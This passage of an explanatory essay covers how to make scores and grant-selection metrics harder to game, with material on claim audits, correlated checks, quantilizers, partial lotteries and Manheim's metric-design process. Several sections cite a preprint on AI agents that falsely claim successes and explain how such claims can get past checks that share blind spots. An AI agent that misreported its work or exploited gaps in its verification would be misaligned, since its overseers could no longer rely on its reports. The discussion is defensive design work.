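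Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, discusses how making scores harder to game can reduce fairness and trust. Participants may see random rewards as unfair because equal work can earn different amounts. People who run a secret system may manipulate it themselves, or participants may persuade them to. Choosing the weights after seeing the results lets officials ignore a measure that people have gamed, but also lets them justify a decision they have already made. Secret weights would have made the pressure inside the World Bank harder for outsiders to detect. They also make it hard for a rejected applicant to find a mistake and appeal.

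Manheim suggests announcing the measures in advance and limiting such choices to their weights, having an uninvolved third party make the choices, or specifying the random procedure beforehand. The funder could publish its criteria and a range for each weight, then draw the weights in public after the deadline. Applicants could check the calculation afterwards but would still bear the risk.

### Auditing claims

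Checks on the underlying claims make faking less rewarding without changing the formula. If a false claim passes check 1 with probability m₁, check 2 with probability m₂ and so on, and the checks make their mistakes independently, it passes all of them with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_K.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), a preprint about rewarding AI agents that work for someone over long periods, presents the product of the checks' miss rates as an upper bound on gaming. Even if every claim is false, the expected share that goes undetected can't be higher than this product. With three checks that each miss 30% of false claims, the bound is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

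The bound applies to all submitted claims. The share of false claims among accepted claims can be much higher. If 900 of 1,000 applicants lie, about 24 false claims pass all three checks. If the 100 true claims also pass, about a fifth of the accepted claims are false. Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false, and that share can exceed the bound if caught claims aren't counted.

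Whether people lie at all depends on the penalty. A false claim is worth making if

chance of passing × gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

If a false claim has a 2.7% chance of passing, a penalty of 3% of the award is enough to deter an applicant who cares only about the average result. Without a penalty, applicants who are caught lose only an award they didn't deserve, so any false claim that is free to make is worth trying.

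Checking everyone is expensive, so a funder might audit a random tenth of its winners. With the same three checks, it would catch just under 10% of false claims, and the penalty would have to be more than nine times the award to deter lying. Few funders could impose such a fine, but an institute that applies every year might lose that much if it were banned from future rounds. The sample has to be unpredictable, because applicants who know which claims the funder will check can lie about the others.

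### When checks share a blind spot

The product is misleading if the checks miss the same things. Suppose 20% of false claims are of a kind that none of the three checks can detect, perhaps because all three rely on documents the applicant wrote. Each check misses 12.5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but the chance of passing all three is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.202.

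About 20% of false claims get past the checks instead of 2.7%, and adding a hundred more checks of the same type wouldn't reduce that below 20%. If the funder knows only the individual miss rates, it can conclude only that the combined rate is no higher than the lowest of them.

Even that conclusion holds only if applicants keep making the same kinds of false claims. Once they discover the blind spot, they can put all their false claims there, and every one will pass. The miss rate that the funder measured on past cheating may therefore be a poor predictor of the miss rate for people who have studied the checks. Manheim gives the example of testing pupils in more subjects, which does not stop those who can cheat on every test in the same way.

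Su recommends reporting gaming separately for each type of check and stating where the checks are not independent. For AI agents, Su distinguishes an agent's own report, a record of the tools it used and a test that runs its output. A funder could similarly combine documents, site visits and data from someone with no stake in the result. A more expensive check of a new kind can be better value than several cheap ones of the same kind, even if the product formula favours the cheap ones.

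More checks also wrongly flag more honest applicants. If each of three independent checks wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants, about 14% of them will be flagged at least once. The funder then has to investigate flagged applicants, or allow each applicant one failed check and miss more of the dishonest ones.

Su tested the full system, which combined audits with several other changes, in a simulation of 3,000-task workloads. False claims fell from 33.3% to 11.5% of the total, whereas giving a bonus for unverified claims left the rate at 33.3%. This is weak evidence about real behaviour, because Su assumed that the simulated agents make fewer false claims when verification is stronger.

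### Selecting less hard

An evaluator can also limit the damage from a bad score by relying on it less. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a version of this called a quantilizer. It starts from a baseline way of choosing that is acceptably safe on average, such as picking at random from plans that competent people would normally make. It then ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q.

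Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options and q is 0.1. The baseline picks each option with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The quantilizer picks each of the top 100 with a probability of 1 in 100 and never picks the others. No option is more than ten times as likely as under the baseline, so if harm is never negative, expected harm is at most ten times the baseline's. For any q, expected harm is at most 1/q times the baseline's.

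Suppose one of the options would do 1,000 units of harm, but the score doesn't count this harm and ranks that option first. The baseline's expected harm from it is 1 and the quantilizer's is 10, while picking the top scorer is certain to do all 1,000 units. Picking the best of n random drafts has a similar guarantee to the quantilizer's, with n in place of 1 ÷ q, because an option can win only if one of the n draws produces it.

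This protection lowers the expected value of the chosen proposal when the score is sound. In the earlier example with 100 honest proposals, the expected value was about 68 for the top scorer. It is about 62 for a random choice from the top ten and 50 for a random choice from the whole pool.

The guarantee also depends on the baseline, which applicants can change. If 5% of proposals are gamed and all of them reach the top tenth, half of the funder's random picks will be gamed. If 10% are gamed, all of the picks could be. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to an AI developer that controls where the options come from than to a funder with an open call.

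Some research funders use a partial lottery, in which they fund the best proposals, reject the weakest and draw lots for the rest. Suppose a funder with 100 proposals funds the top ten and draws ten more from the next 20. With the same distributions as before, the true values of the ten lottery winners average about 1.3 points lower than those of the proposals ranked 11th to 20th, a small loss when true values have a standard deviation of 10.

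In return, the funder no longer has to make fine distinctions that its scores can't support, and an applicant in the middle of the lottery band gains nothing from a few extra points. The edges of the band are still cutoffs, but crossing one changes the chance of funding by only 50 percentage points. As with smoothing, this weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional health research, by lottery among proposals that meet its standard. In a 2020 survey of applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues, 63% considered this acceptable and 25% did not. Only 40% supported lotteries for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which gives little support to the hope that lotteries save applicants work. The survey didn't measure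 gaming or compare the research that resulted.

Manheim describes a simpler way to limit selection, which is to reward people for reaching a fixed standard instead of for the highest score. This removes the reason to exaggerate beyond the standard, but people may treat a limit as a target. For example, once airlines had to record crew hours under a rule that capped them, they tried to keep staff as close to the cap as possible, and crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

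### Designing the score before using it

Manheim combines many of these ideas into a six-step process for designing metrics. The funder could apply it as follows.

1. Understand the system. The funder works out what makes projects succeed, who will use the scores and whom they will affect. This might have warned it against handing out the timetable template.
2. Identify the goals. If some board members want reliable results and others want bold ideas, the funder should settle this before choosing weights, since a single total would only hide the disagreement.
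3. Decide which properties the score needs. Manheim lists availability, cost, immediacy, simplicity, trust, fairness and resistance to corruption. A public funder may need fairness more than speed, which would count against secret weights.
4. List possible measures, including expert judgement, and what each of them leaves out.
5. Plan how to use the measures, and imagine how the plan could fail. Manheim calls one such exercise "pre-gaming".
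6. Set a date for reviewing the score, and decide what would trigger an earlier review.

Pre-gaming takes little effort. The funder could ask a few colleagues to get the worst project they can think of to a score of 70. They would soon find that a proposal with no evidence can pass, and that relabelling a project's risk can add more points than improving the project. Manheim warns against fixing each problem by dictating exactly how people must work. Requiring teachers to spend set hours on lesson planning, for example, stops them from choosing the activities that would help their pupils most.

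For the review in the sixth step, the funder should track a measure outside the score that would get worse if people were gaming the score. In Manheim's example, a sales bonus leads staff to pressure customers, which would reduce repeat sales. The funder could follow up on a random sample of finished projects and check whether high scorers still do better than low scorers.

Manheim supports the process with examples but doesn't test whether organisations that follow it have less gaming. The effort should match the stakes, since a small grant scheme doesn't warrant months of analysis. If the likely distortion outweighs the benefit of better incentives, Manheim recommends not attaching rewards to the measure. A funder could still use the scores to tell applicants where their proposals are weak, and leave the decision to a panel that doesn't see the totals.
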